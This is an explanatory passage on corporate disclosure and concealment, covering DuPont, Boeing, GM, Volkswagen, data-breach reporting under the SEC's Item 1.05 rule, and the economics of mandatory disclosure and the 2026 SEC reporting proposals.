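Since 1977, US law has required companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately about information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The EPA alleged that DuPont had failed to report such information. The agency received it in 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had sued DuPont on behalf of a farmer whose cattle were dying. DuPont asked a court to stop him from sharing its documents with the government, but the court refused.

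DuPont settled with the EPA in 2005 for $16.5 million, without admitting it had broken the law. Nathaniel Rich reported in The New York Times Magazine in 2016 that products made with PFOA had brought DuPont about $1 billion a year in profit, so the settlement equaled about six days of that profit. Lawsuits over illness cost far more, including a settlement of about $671 million in 2017. Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales still concluded in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017) that polluting had been a rational choice for DuPont, given a reasonable estimate of the chance of getting caught. They attribute this partly to the company's control over most of the information.

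### Matching the check to the deception

The EPA had no way to notice that DuPont had left out facts. A regulator can look for missing facts in the same places as buried research, such as contractors' records and competitors' tests. Withholding a fact doesn't always break a rule. Boeing, for example, had no duty to share the result of a simulator test in which one of its pilots needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, compared with the four-second response assumed in federal guidelines. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee, describes the test.

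Boeing's statement about the "normal operating envelope" was a narrow answer based on outdated information. A regulator can ask what has changed since the applicant last described the system, and require a named person to confirm in writing that the description is still correct. The same committee found that Boeing staff had planned in 2013 to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, partly to avoid extra certification work. An inspector who asked only about new systems might have received a technically defensible answer that left out MCAS.

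Volkswagen's emissions test results were real measurements, but the cars behaved differently on the road. More of the same tests would have given the regulator more false reassurance, so a regulator has to test in ways the company can't predict.

### What brought the facts out

| Company | What it withheld | Time before the regulator learned of it | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Wider use of MCAS | About 2 years | A fatal crash |
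| GM | Link between switch and airbags | About 20 months | An expert in a lawsuit |
| Volkswagen | Software that recognized tests | About 7 years | Independent road tests |
| DuPont | PFOA in a newborn and in drinking water | About 20 years | Documents from a lawsuit |

The time before exposure seems to depend on how easily someone can trace the harm. Investigators examine every airliner crash, but not every case of kidney cancer near a chemical plant. Companies still concealing a hazard don't appear in the table, so the typical hazard may stay hidden longer than those listed.

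An accident can reveal a hazard without showing that the company knew about it. Investigators learned from messages between Boeing's pilots what the pilots had known. Lawsuits often uncover such records, but they start after someone has been hurt, and a confidential settlement can hide the records again. Of these methods, only the road tests found the problem without an injury lawsuit or a plane crash first.

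No employee was the first to tell the regulator in any of the four cases. Volkswagen's employee spoke up when officials already had strong evidence, though he probably shortened the dispute.

### Who inside the company can tell the regulator

A company's staff can mislead a regulator because nobody has told the staff the truth. Boeing's chief technical pilot learned by accident that MCAS was being used more widely, and his colleague replied that "no one told us that was the case". At GM, the people investigating the airbags did not know that an engineer had changed the switch. Regulators should therefore be able to question the engineers who design and test a system, as well as the staff they normally deal with.

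Finding out what a company withheld is harder when the regulator delegates part of its work to the company's employees. The FAA lets certain Boeing employees check designs on its behalf. The House committee found that one of them, who reported to Boeing managers, raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them to the FAA. Both problems contributed to the crashes.

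The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself instead of delegating some of it. But in a draft internal survey that the committee cites, 43% of responding FAA safety staff thought the agency delegated too much. In the same survey, 34% named fear of retribution as a reason employees don't report safety problems, which suggests that information can be withheld inside a regulator too.

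A 2020 law forbids managers to interfere with employees who act for the FAA. It also requires manufacturers to give the FAA information about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Interference may have continued after the law passed. Newsmax reports that in September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, a small amount for a company of its size, partly for interfering with the independence of safety officials.

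Delegated certification also depends on accurate factory records. Boeing employees "stamp" each completed step, and the company relies on these stamps when it certifies to the FAA that a plane is airworthy. In 2024 Boeing told prosecutors that workers at its South Carolina plant had stamped incomplete steps. Boeing had already received hundreds of internal reports about improper stamping. An inspector can't detect this from the paperwork and has to compare a sample of stamps with the actual planes.

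### Which remedies have worked

GM and DuPont concealed known hazards despite a duty to report them, but the duty gave prosecutors and the EPA a clear violation to pursue. Such a duty works better when companies expect enforcement. In 2014, the year of the GM scandal, carmakers recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States, more than twice the previous record. The increase could mean that they had been concealing known defects or that they became more cautious about minor ones.

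A temporary reduction in penalties can lead companies to disclose old information. In 1991 the EPA offered chemical companies limited fines if they handed in studies they should already have reported, and it received more than 10,000. The reporting duty alone had apparently worked badly for more than a decade, although many of the studies may have contained nothing alarming.

Rewards seem to encourage whistleblowers more than legal protection alone. In a study of exposed frauds, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees uncovered 41% of cases in health care, compared with 14% elsewhere. Health care employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, though fraud there may also be easier for staff to notice. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

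After the GM case, Congress offered vehicle-industry whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. The first award, more than $24 million, went in 2021 to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported engine defects five years earlier. An employee deciding whether to speak up today can't be sure whether or when they will be paid.

Regulators' own tests are among the best-supported methods. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA began testing cars in ways it did not announce, and in 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose emissions software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles. The company's US business pleaded guilty in 2022. Such tests work when the regulator can buy the product and measure the harm cheaply, so they would not have found PFOA in a worker's baby.

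Company fines fall on shareholders. Penalties on individuals address that problem, but the four cases provide little evidence on whether such penalties deter anyone. US courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison, and a German court convicted four former managers in 2025. In the Boeing case, prosecutors charged only one person, who was acquitted. When many people each know part of the truth, it is hard to prove that one of them intended to deceive.

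When Boeing's 2025 agreement ends, the company's chief executive and finance chief must certify that it has reported any evidence of fraud on regulators or airlines. Knowingly signing a false certificate would be a crime. This gives them a reason to ask their staff about such evidence, although they could also protect themselves by collecting signed assurances without checking them.

### When the duty to report discourages looking

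Critics argue that heavy reporting duties discourage companies from investigating, just as compulsory publication can discourage testing. A carmaker has five days to report a safety defect once it determines that one exists, so its staff can delay the report by not reaching that conclusion. GM's "offline" investigation fits this concern, as does a 2008 GM training presentation that listed 69 words employees should avoid in writing, including "defect" and "safety".

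Suppose the company in the earlier example has received a complaint and thinks there is a 20% chance of a real fault. If it investigates and has to report what it finds, it expects to lose $12 million (20% of $60 million) plus the cost of investigating. If the law punishes companies only for what they knew, the company loses nothing by ignoring the complaint.

Suppose the law punishes a company as heavily for a fault it should have found as for one it knew about, with a penalty of $400 million and the same 20% chance of discovery. Ignoring the complaint then costs $16 million on average (20% × 20% × $400 million). The company will investigate if doing so costs less than $4 million. In 1983, a US court took a similar view in an earlier case involving GM, holding that a carmaker's duty also covers defects it should have recognized.

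That rule depends on a warning sign, such as a complaint, that a court can later point to. Without one, the regulator needs the power to order tests. For decades the EPA generally had to show that an existing chemical might be risky, or that people were heavily exposed to it, before it could require testing, so a company with no data was in a stronger position than one that had some. In 2016 Congress made it easier for the EPA to order tests.

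## Judging delay in reporting data breaches

A company that stays silent about weak profits still has to report them within months. If hackers copy its customer records, it may never be forced to reveal the theft, because the records are still in place, customers notice nothing, and outsiders have no particular reason to ask.

Silence also costs the company very little. Suppose 2 of every 100 companies suffer a serious breach in a year, and disclosing it would lower the value of each by 5%. If both stay silent, investors who know these odds will pay only 0.1% less for a silent company (2% of 5%).

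The company may also not know about the breach, or how bad it is. Audit Analytics' *Trends in Cybersecurity Report* (2020) examined breaches that listed companies had disclosed since 2011. On average, companies took 108 days to discover an attack and another 49 days to disclose it. The median was 30 days for each step, so a few very long delays raised both averages. Only the second delay can be strategic withholding, and companies spend part of it finding out what the hackers took.

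### Yahoo and Uber

| | Yahoo | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Learned of the breach | December 2014 | November 2016 |
| What hackers took | Data on more than 500 million accounts | Data on 57 million riders and drivers |
| Told the public | September 2016 | November 2017 |
| Delay | 21 months | 12 months |
| Legal result | $35 million SEC penalty in 2018 | $148 million settlement with US states in 2018; security chief convicted in 2022 |

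According to the SEC, Yahoo's security team knew within days that Russian hackers had stolen the data, and senior managers and lawyers heard about it. Yahoo still described breaches only as a risk in its reports to investors. In July 2016 it agreed to sell its main business to Verizon and stated in the contract that it knew of no significant breach. After Yahoo disclosed this theft and a larger one from 2013, Verizon cut the price by $350 million, ten times the SEC's penalty. A buyer who gets such a statement in writing is better protected than an ordinary shareholder, who can only read the annual report.

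Uber was not yet a listed company, but it was already under investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over a 2014 breach. Its security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the FTC ten days before he learned of the new one. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. New managers disclosed the breach a year later. A jury found Sullivan guilty of obstructing the FTC's investigation and failing to report a felony, and he received three years' probation, as Austin recounts in *Whose data breach is it anyway?*

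### Attacks that outsiders revealed

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied whether companies hide their worst cyberattacks, and summarize the results in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They collected data on 276 attacks on US listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider, such as the hacker or a customer whose data had been stolen, then revealed it.

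| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then revealed by others |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Severity, from 0 to 10 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Share price change within three days | −0.3% | −1.5% |
| Share price change within a month | −0.7% | −3.6% |
| Analysts following the company | 14 | 10 |

Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) used one-month price changes in Dye's model to estimate how suspicious investors must be before a manager discloses an attack. At the disclosure threshold, the loss from disclosing equals the loss from staying silent. The loss from staying silent is the probability investors assign to a hidden attack, multiplied by the average loss from hidden attacks. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, the threshold is twice their average of 0.72%, or 1.44%. Dividing this by the 3.56% average loss from withheld attacks gives a probability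 of 40%. Investors would rarely be that suspicious unless something had already leaked.

The price changes probably exaggerate how much worse the withheld attacks were, because investors may have been reacting partly to the concealment. The severity score avoids this problem because it depends on facts such as the type and number of records stolen. But it differs much less between the groups, and the difference could be due to chance.

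The researchers put the remaining 86 attacks in a separate group because the companies called them immaterial after they came to light. That is reasonable for a study of whether companies hide what they should disclose, but it removes small attacks from the withheld group while leaving them in the disclosed group, which makes withheld attacks look worse by comparison. The data also exclude attacks that nobody revealed.

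Companies that withheld attacks also tended to have weaker corporate governance and a lower risk of lawsuits. An investor should therefore find silence less reassuring at a small company that few analysts follow. Insider trades may also help an investor judge the silence. In a follow-up, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before withheld attacks came to light. Managers were less likely to trade this way when state law clearly required them to report an attack.

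### When the SEC's clock starts

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that sets a deadline for disclosing serious breaches. Since December 2023 most listed US companies have had to follow these steps:

1. After discovering an incident, the company decides "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material.
2. If it is, the company files a report under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days of that decision (Weil's *SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Requirements Begin* summarizes this deadline).
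3. The report describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely impact. If the company doesn't know some of this yet, it adds the information later.

A company can postpone reporting a data breach only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Justice Department twice approved a delay for AT&T in 2024. AT&T learned on April 19 that hackers claimed to have taken customers' call records, and it disclosed the theft twelve weeks later, on July 12.

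The four days begin with the company's own decision, so two companies with the same breach can both meet the deadline and still disclose it two weeks apart:

| Date | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 2 | Finds an intruder in its network | Finds an intruder in its network |
| Friday, March 6 | Learns that customer records are gone | Learns that customer records are gone |
| Monday, March 9 | Decides the breach is material | Waits for its consultants' full report |
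| Friday, March 13 | Files by the deadline | Still waiting |
| Monday, March 23 | | Decides the breach is material |
| Friday, March 27 | | Files by the deadline |

Company B may still have broken the rule by taking too long to decide. The SEC has said that a company can't wait for a complete investigation if it already knows enough, and that deliberately postponing a committee meeting counts as unreasonable delay. But an outsider sees only the filing and can't tell when the company knew enough. An auditor or regulator should ask when security staff first told the lawyers and senior managers about the breach.

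Sometimes security staff don't tell managers about an incident, so managers can't take the step that starts the reporting deadline. Austin cites a survey by VikingCloud, a security company, in which 48% of 200 cybersecurity experts said they had not told their own leadership about at least one material incident in the past year. VikingCloud benefits from worries about such incidents, and the respondents may have used "material" loosely.

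### How companies have used the rule

Most companies that report a breach on Form 8-K now do so under Item 8.01, a voluntary item with no deadline. The law firm Debevoise counted 29 companies that had filed under Item 1.05 by May 2026 and 50 under Item 8.01, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Five had used both, so 74 companies had filed in 29 months. A&O Shearman puts the number of exchange-listed companies at about 4,700, so fewer than 2% had filed either kind of report.

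Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes how companies moved to the voluntary item after SEC staff objected in May 2024 to using Item 1.05 for immaterial incidents. *Cyber Disclosure* (2025) reports that 26 companies had used Item 1.05 by February 2025. If Debevoise counted the same way both times, only three more used it in the next 15 months.

Other counts differ somewhat, so the exact numbers are uncertain. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (Valdetero and van Wengen, 2025) reports 26 voluntary and 15 mandatory filers since April 2024. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) reports 36 companies under Item 1.05 by November 2025, more than Debevoise counted six months later.

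At most five of the 50 voluntary filers later reported the same incident as material. The other incidents may have been minor, but a company can also file voluntarily to avoid accusations of secrecy and never conclude that the breach was material. An investor who sees an Item 8.01 filing should ask when the company expects to finish its assessment, and later compare the result with the costs in its accounts.

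The rule seems to have made disclosure faster. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a University of Washington thesis, finds that companies became more likely to report breaches on Form 8-K and disclosed them far sooner after discovery. The first reports were shorter and less specific, but they more often discussed whether the incident was material, and companies more often followed up with another report. We would expect this if companies now report before they know the full extent of a breach.

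Share prices reacted more strongly to 8-K reports than to other breach disclosures, even after adjustment for severity. This was true throughout the period the thesis covers, including before the rule, so it doesn't show that the rule made the reports more informative. Companies may always have used Form 8-K for breaches that mattered more to investors in ways a severity measure doesn't capture.

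Block found that share prices fell by an average of 3.07% from the day before an Item 1.05 filing to five trading days after it. They fell by 7.49% at companies worth less than $2 billion and rose by 0.43% at larger companies.

These figures come from only 54 filings, and Block did not adjust them for movements in the wider market. He treated each filing as a separate event, although some were probably updates on the same attack. UnitedHealth, for example, appears three times. He also seems to have sorted companies by their market value when he collected the data, rather than before the filing. If so, a company whose shares had fallen sharply since the breach was more likely to count as small, which could exaggerate the difference between small and large companies.

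### Finding the date of discovery

Other records can show how long a company waited. Every US state requires companies to notify people after certain thefts of their personal data, and some states publish the notices. Maine's list, for example, gives the date each breach happened and the date the company discovered it. An investor can compare these dates with the Form 8-K.

The company itself supplies the discovery date, and it may give the day it finished reviewing the stolen files rather than the day it found the intruder. Evidence from outside the company can help check the date. If the company's website went down on May 3 and a hacker group posted samples of its data on May 10, it probably knew about the attack well before a stated discovery date of June 20. A hacker's claim alone is weaker evidence, because criminals sometimes exaggerate what they stole or repost old data.

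### SolarWinds and the limits of enforcement

The SEC's best-known case on cybersecurity disclosure achieved little. In 2020 the software company SolarWinds revealed that hackers, later linked to Russia, had hidden malicious code in updates it sent to customers. The SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had exaggerated how secure the company was and that SolarWinds' first report of the attack was misleading.

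In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case, including the claims about that report, which he said relied on hindsight. He let the SEC pursue its claim about a security statement on the company's website, but the SEC dropped what remained of the case in November 2025. A company that reports an attack within days can therefore feel safer about leaving out what it hasn't yet confirmed. The ruling is less reassuring for a company that publishes false claims about its security before an attack.

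The case did not test the 2023 rule, which came too late to apply. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that by May 2026 the SEC had not brought a case specifically over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing, but it predicts one in 2026 or 2027. That seems unlikely, because the SEC had just dropped the SolarWinds case and its chairman wants fewer disclosure requirements.

### Whether to keep the rule

In 2025 five banking associations petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05. They argued that public notice can interfere with a company's response to an attack and with police investigations, and that investors confuse mandatory with voluntary filings. They also said criminals use the rule to pressure victims. In November 2023, before the rule had taken effect, a ransomware group complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the group's attack.

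Early notice could help attackers if it reveals a weakness the company hasn't fixed. The rule partly addresses this by letting a company withhold technical details that would impede its response. An attacker's threat to report the victim is also a limited problem, because it works only until the company discloses the attack.

The complaint about confusion is more convincing. The same incident can appear under either item, depending on how quickly and cautiously the company judges it. But rescinding Item 1.05 would leave investors with even less information about that judgment.

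Consumer Reports, the Consumer Federation of America and two other groups want to keep the rule, and the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists their July 2025 letter. Some evidence supports their position. Companies already had to disclose material attacks under general securities law before 2023, yet Amir and colleagues found 47 that companies had withheld. The thesis found that companies disclosed attacks faster under the specific deadline. Evidence that the filings have helped attackers seems mostly anecdotal.

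The five associations repeated their request in April 2026 (freewritings.law), after SEC Chair Atkins began a wider review of disclosure rules (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). They also want to end the annual report's section on how companies manage cybersecurity risk, because no other risk has its own requirement like this. If the SEC keeps the rules, they ask for explicit protection from lawsuits over forward-looking statements about an incident (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures*, 2026). This protection could make companies more willing to estimate the damage early, but it could also make them less careful.

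Confidential reports to the government won't replace the disclosures investors get under Item 1.05. According to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a separate rule is expected to take effect in early 2027 and cover most companies in 16 critical sectors. They would have to report substantial incidents to the US cybersecurity agency within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The reports could help the agency warn other potential victims, but shareholders wouldn't see them. The 72 hours would start when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so the company couldn't gain time by delaying a decision about materiality.

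In late November 2026, Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) described the SEC's reforms of risk and governance disclosure as still to come. The SEC had apparently not proposed to repeal Item 1.05, so the four-day deadline still applied at the start of December. Even if the SEC proposes a repeal in 2027, companies will have to meet it until a final rule takes effect.

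## Deciding whether to require disclosure

If unraveling worked perfectly, a law requiring disclosure would add almost nothing. In the five-grade example, companies of grades 2 to 5 prove their grades voluntarily, and any company that stays silent must be grade 1, so a mandate would only create paperwork for grade 1 companies. Justifying a mandate therefore requires either a failure of one of the conditions for unraveling or a benefit to people outside the company.

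### What a mandate can add

In the example where a quarter of companies don't know their own value, half of all companies stay silent and sell for 33.3, including the uninformed ones. If a law made every informed company publish its value, and a regulator could enforce it, only the uninformed companies would stay silent, and investors would pay 50 for them. Companies that had been withholding their values would lose what they gained by staying silent, and the uninformed companies would no longer be underpriced because of them.

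A company also ignores what its figures are worth to people other than its own investors. Suppose publishing costs it 10 and saves its investors 8 in research, while suppliers and investors in rival companies save another 5. Publishing would bring a net gain of 3, but the company stays silent because it and its investors would together lose 2. Jovanovic's objection that disclosure mostly moves money between companies doesn't apply here, because publishing saves people research they would otherwise do.

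The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), its proposal to let companies report every six months, mentions that a mandate also commits companies to frequent reporting. A company that is free to choose can't credibly promise to keep reporting often, so investors may give it less credit for being open today. Common rules also make companies easier to compare, and they come with checks and penalties. Two top executives must certify a US company's quarterly report, and an outside accountant must review it. The SEC doesn't require either for a press release containing the same figures.

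### How the freedom to hide encourages risk

A manager who can hide bad results has a reason to gamble. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, show this with a choice between two projects. The safe one is always worth 4, while the risky one is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0, an average of 3. Investors can't see which one the manager picks, and he cares only about what they think the company is worth before the result comes out.

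Suppose a manager can choose a safe project worth 4 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0, and has a 40% chance of getting early proof of the result. If investors expect the safe project, they value a silent company at 4. The manager can then secretly choose the risky project, publish a result of 6 and hide a result of 0. This gets him 5 on average when he has proof and 4 when he doesn't, or 4.4 overall, so he picks the risky project. Investors work this out and lower the price of a silent company to 2.25, which leaves him with 3 on average. Returning to the safe project would get him 4 with proof but only 2.25 without it, or 2.95 on average, so he stays with the risky one.

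A law that made him publish whatever proof he had would help him. He could no longer hide a 0, so he would choose the safe project and get 4. A ban on publishing anything early would work too, as long as he cared at least slightly about the final result.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the manager's payoff can fall to about half of the best attainable, but no lower. It comes close to that limit when the risky project has a small chance of a very large payoff. Suppose the safe project is worth 100, the risky one has a 1% chance of being worth 5,300 and is otherwise worth nothing (53 on average), and the manager has proof of the project's value 10% of the time. If investors expect the risky project, they pay about 47.7 for a silent company. The manager would then get slightly less than 53 on average by switching to the safe project, so he stays with the risky one and its average of 53,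 although the safe project is worth nearly twice as much.

Outsiders who can publish bad results, such as short sellers, discourage the manager from gambling. If they are more likely than he is to have proof of the results, he becomes too cautious. If both are equally likely to have it, he picks the best project. The result is theoretical, and a manager who cared only about the final outcome would have no reason to gamble. It suggests looking most closely at companies whose managers depend on today's share price and whose projects outsiders can't observe.

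### What a mandate can cost

Much of the cost of reporting is fixed, so it weighs most on small companies. Competitors can also use what a company has to publish. Matthias Breuer, Christian Leuz and Steven Vanhaverbeke studied size thresholds in European reporting rules and a German reform that made private companies actually publish their accounts. They found that forced publication discouraged innovation and concentrated the remaining innovation in a few large companies. A mandate to publish every test result can also discourage companies from testing.

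Companies can escape a mandate by leaving public markets. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US reporting rules, more companies "went dark", meaning they stopped filing with the SEC while their shares still traded. In a 2008 study, Leuz, Alexander Triantis and Tracy Yue Wang attribute the increase largely to the law, but find that many of these companies were also in distress or had poor prospects. Share prices fell sharply when companies went dark, so investors did treat that silence as bad news.

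But reporting costs explain little of the longer decline in new listings. Michael Ewens and colleagues (2024) estimate that regulatory costs account for about 7% of the fall after 2000 in companies' likelihood of going public. They think plentiful private funding and changes in acquisitions probably mattered more.

### What past mandates did

In 1964, George Stigler tested the effect of the first federal securities laws by comparing new shares issued in the 1920s with those issued after the Second World War. In both periods, buyers lost about a fifth of their investment in the first year relative to the market, so he concluded that the laws had done little for them. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman said that his data contained errors and in fact showed an improvement. The two periods also differed in many ways besides their securities laws.

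George Benston (1973) compared the roughly 62% of New York Stock Exchange companies that already published their sales when Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act in 1934 with the 38% that did not. If investors valued the new information, the law should have affected the second group's share prices more, but he found no meaningful difference. Nearly all of these companies already published their profits, however, so he was testing the value of one extra figure. If the law made investors trust the whole market more, both groups would have gained and his comparison would have missed it.

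The evidence from companies whose shares traded over the counter, outside the exchanges, is more favorable. In 1964 Congress extended the rules to the large companies in this group. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) compared the most affected companies with listed ones that already followed the rules. Between the law's proposal and the date it took effect, the affected companies' shares returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than the listed companies' shares. In the weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply, the gain was about 3.5%. Some of these gains may have been transfers from insiders, who could no longer profit as easily at other shareholders' expense, so the law may have created less wealth than the gains in share prices.

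Bushee and Leuz (2005) studied a rule that, from 1999, required companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for small stocks, to file with the SEC or leave. More than 2,600 left, about three quarters of those that had not been filing, and most of them moved to the less regulated Pink Sheets. Shares became easier to trade in companies that started filing and also in those that had been filing all along, perhaps because investors no longer suspected every company on that market. A study of only the companies that started filing would have missed both the exits and the benefit to existing filers.

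In Europe, enforcement seems to have mattered more than the text of the rules. Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Leuz (2013) examined the European Union's switch to international accounting standards in 2005 and found that trading became easier only in five countries that also strengthened enforcement at about that time. In a 2016 study, they used differences in when countries implemented two EU directives, on market abuse and transparency, to estimate the directives' effects. Trading became easier after implementation, but mostly in countries that applied the directives strictly and already had stronger regulation, so sharing the same rules did not close the gap between countries with weak and strong regulators.

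Most of these designs compare affected companies with unaffected ones, so they can't show what a mandate does to the whole market. Suppose a rule raises the value of affected companies by 3% and that of others by 2%. The comparison shows a gain of 1%. If investors only move money from unaffected companies to affected ones, so that the affected group gains 1% and an equally large unaffected group loses 1%, the comparison shows a gain of 2% although the market has gained nothing. Leuz and Peter Wysocki, in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (2016), say that researchers generally lack evidence on these market-wide effects, even though the economic case for regulation depends on them. We can be fairly confident that enforced mandates make shares easier to trade, but it is much less certain whether their total benefits exceed their costs.

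### How often companies should report

The SEC has changed the required reporting frequency before. It required quarterly sales figures from 1946 to 1953 and half-yearly reports from 1955, and has required quarterly reports since 1970.

Renhui Fu, Arthur Kraft and Huai Zhang (2012) studied these changes, along with differences between companies at the time, and found that more frequent reporting was associated with smaller information gaps between investors and a lower cost of raising money. But Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018) found that companies that moved to more frequent reporting invested much less than companies that didn't, which they attribute to managers focusing on the short term.

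The United Kingdom, which required quarterly updates from 2007 to 2014, offers a newer test. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found no clear effect of the requirement on investment. After it ended, fewer than 10% of companies stopped quarterly reporting by the end of 2015, and those that did lost some analyst coverage. The British updates could be mostly narrative, so this is a weaker test of full quarterly accounts. Even so, it makes it hard for either side to support its case by citing British short-termism.

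Longer waits between earnings announcements favor investors who have other ways to learn about a company. Robert Stoumbos (2023) finds that the information gap between investors grows steadily after each announcement and closes at the next. In the meantime, large funds can buy satellite images of a retailer's parking lots, which ordinary investors usually can't.

### What the SEC proposed in 2026

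In 2026 the SEC proposed four changes that would reduce what companies have to publish.

| Proposed | Change | What a company could stop publishing |
|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Optional half-yearly reports | Full reports for the first and third quarters |
| May 19 | Fewer companies under full requirements | An auditor's opinion on its internal controls, and much detail on executive pay |
| May 29 | Withdrawal of the 2024 climate rules | Nothing it publishes now, because the rules never took effect |
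| November 13 | Less disclosure of executive pay | Pay of most executives below the top two, and perks worth up to $150,000 each |

The SEC had apparently adopted none of the proposals by the start of December. A&O Shearman expects final rules on some of them in early 2027, but doubts that they will all survive a change of administration.

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (CCMR, 2026) summarizes the SEC's three arguments for half-yearly reports: managers would think further ahead, voluntary earnings releases would fill the gap between reports, and lower costs would bring more companies to public markets. The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Regime For Public Companies* (2026) gives the SEC's estimates of those costs as $330,000 a year for three quarterly reports and $132,000 for one half-yearly report. At a discount rate of 8%, the saving of $198,000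 a year is worth about $2.5 million. A company worth $500 million would therefore gain from reporting less often only if doing so lowered the value of its shares by less than 0.5%.

*Economic Analysis of the SEC's Proposed Rule on Semiannual Reporting* (Alquist and Lewis, 2026) reports that the SEC estimates market-wide benefits of about $394 million a year and costs of about $159 million. These totals include only the effects the SEC could estimate in dollars, and the SEC also lists harms to other investors and companies that an individual company is unlikely to consider.

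MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that, as of August 8, 99.5% of more than 170,000 original letters opposed the SEC's proposal to replace quarterly reporting. The letters show strong feeling but don't establish who is right. SEC chairman Paul Atkins says half-yearly reporting has caused no significant problems in Britain, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Atkins* (2026). Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Comment Letter on the SEC’s Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) cites research that links voluntary quarterly reporting in Britain and the EU to earnings surprises and more volatile share prices.

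Many companies might keep publishing quarterly figures anyway, which would reduce the savings. The Legal 500's *What Public Companies Need To Know* (2026) mentions pressure from lenders, underwriters and analysts to do so. But only 32% of the analysts and portfolio managers in a CFA Institute survey expected companies to continue filing quarterly voluntarily, according to Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026).

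How much investors could learn from a company's silence depends on when the company chose it. A company would choose its reporting schedule once a year, in its annual report, so investors could infer little about the first quarter from a missing report. The choice itself could be informative if a company switched to half-yearly reporting just as its business weakened. Investors would be most suspicious of a half-yearly filer that published earnings releases in good quarters and then skipped one. It would almost certainly have the figures, and publishing them would cost little, so the conditions for unraveling would nearly hold.

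The May 19 proposal would raise the threshold for full requirements from $700 million of publicly held shares to $2 billion. About 81% of companies would fall below it, but they account for 6.5% of the value of such shares, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Supporters can argue that the companies holding most of investors' money would still be subject to the full rules. Critics want to keep auditors' oversight, and smaller companies tend to have fewer analysts to replace it.

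Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) studied small companies that were already exempt from the auditor's opinion on internal controls. They estimate that these companies saved about $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014 but lost about $719 million in earnings because some didn't fix weaknesses in their controls. A newly exempt company's managers would still have to assess its controls, so investors would see a favorable statement that no auditor had checked. Dropping the auditor's opinion to save money would be weak evidence of a problem on its own, but stronger evidence if the auditor had found a weakness the year before.

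The same proposal would let these companies stop disclosing the ratio of the chief executive's pay to the median employee's and stop holding shareholder votes on pay (Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026)). Shareholders would lose the information in the ratio, and without the votes they would also have one less way to respond to what they already knew.

The SEC's climate rules would have required companies to report some of the costs of severe weather, and larger companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions if these were material. The SEC suspended the rules in 2024 while opponents challenged them in court. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins argues that "an avalanche" of unimportant information burdens companies without protecting investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Draws Accounting Board Into Semiannual Reporting Plan*. Supporters want comparable figures, and some of the benefits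 would go to people who own no shares. Benedikt Downar and colleagues (2021) found that after the UK made listed companies publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European companies.

Investors may already penalize silence about emissions. Ella Mae Matsumura, Rachna Prakash and Sandra Vera-Muñoz (2014) found that the median S&P 500 company that disclosed its emissions was worth about $2.3 billion more than a comparable one that didn't, though better management may explain the difference. Silence also doesn't reliably mean high emissions, because a company may never have measured them or may face investors who disagree about what a good figure is.

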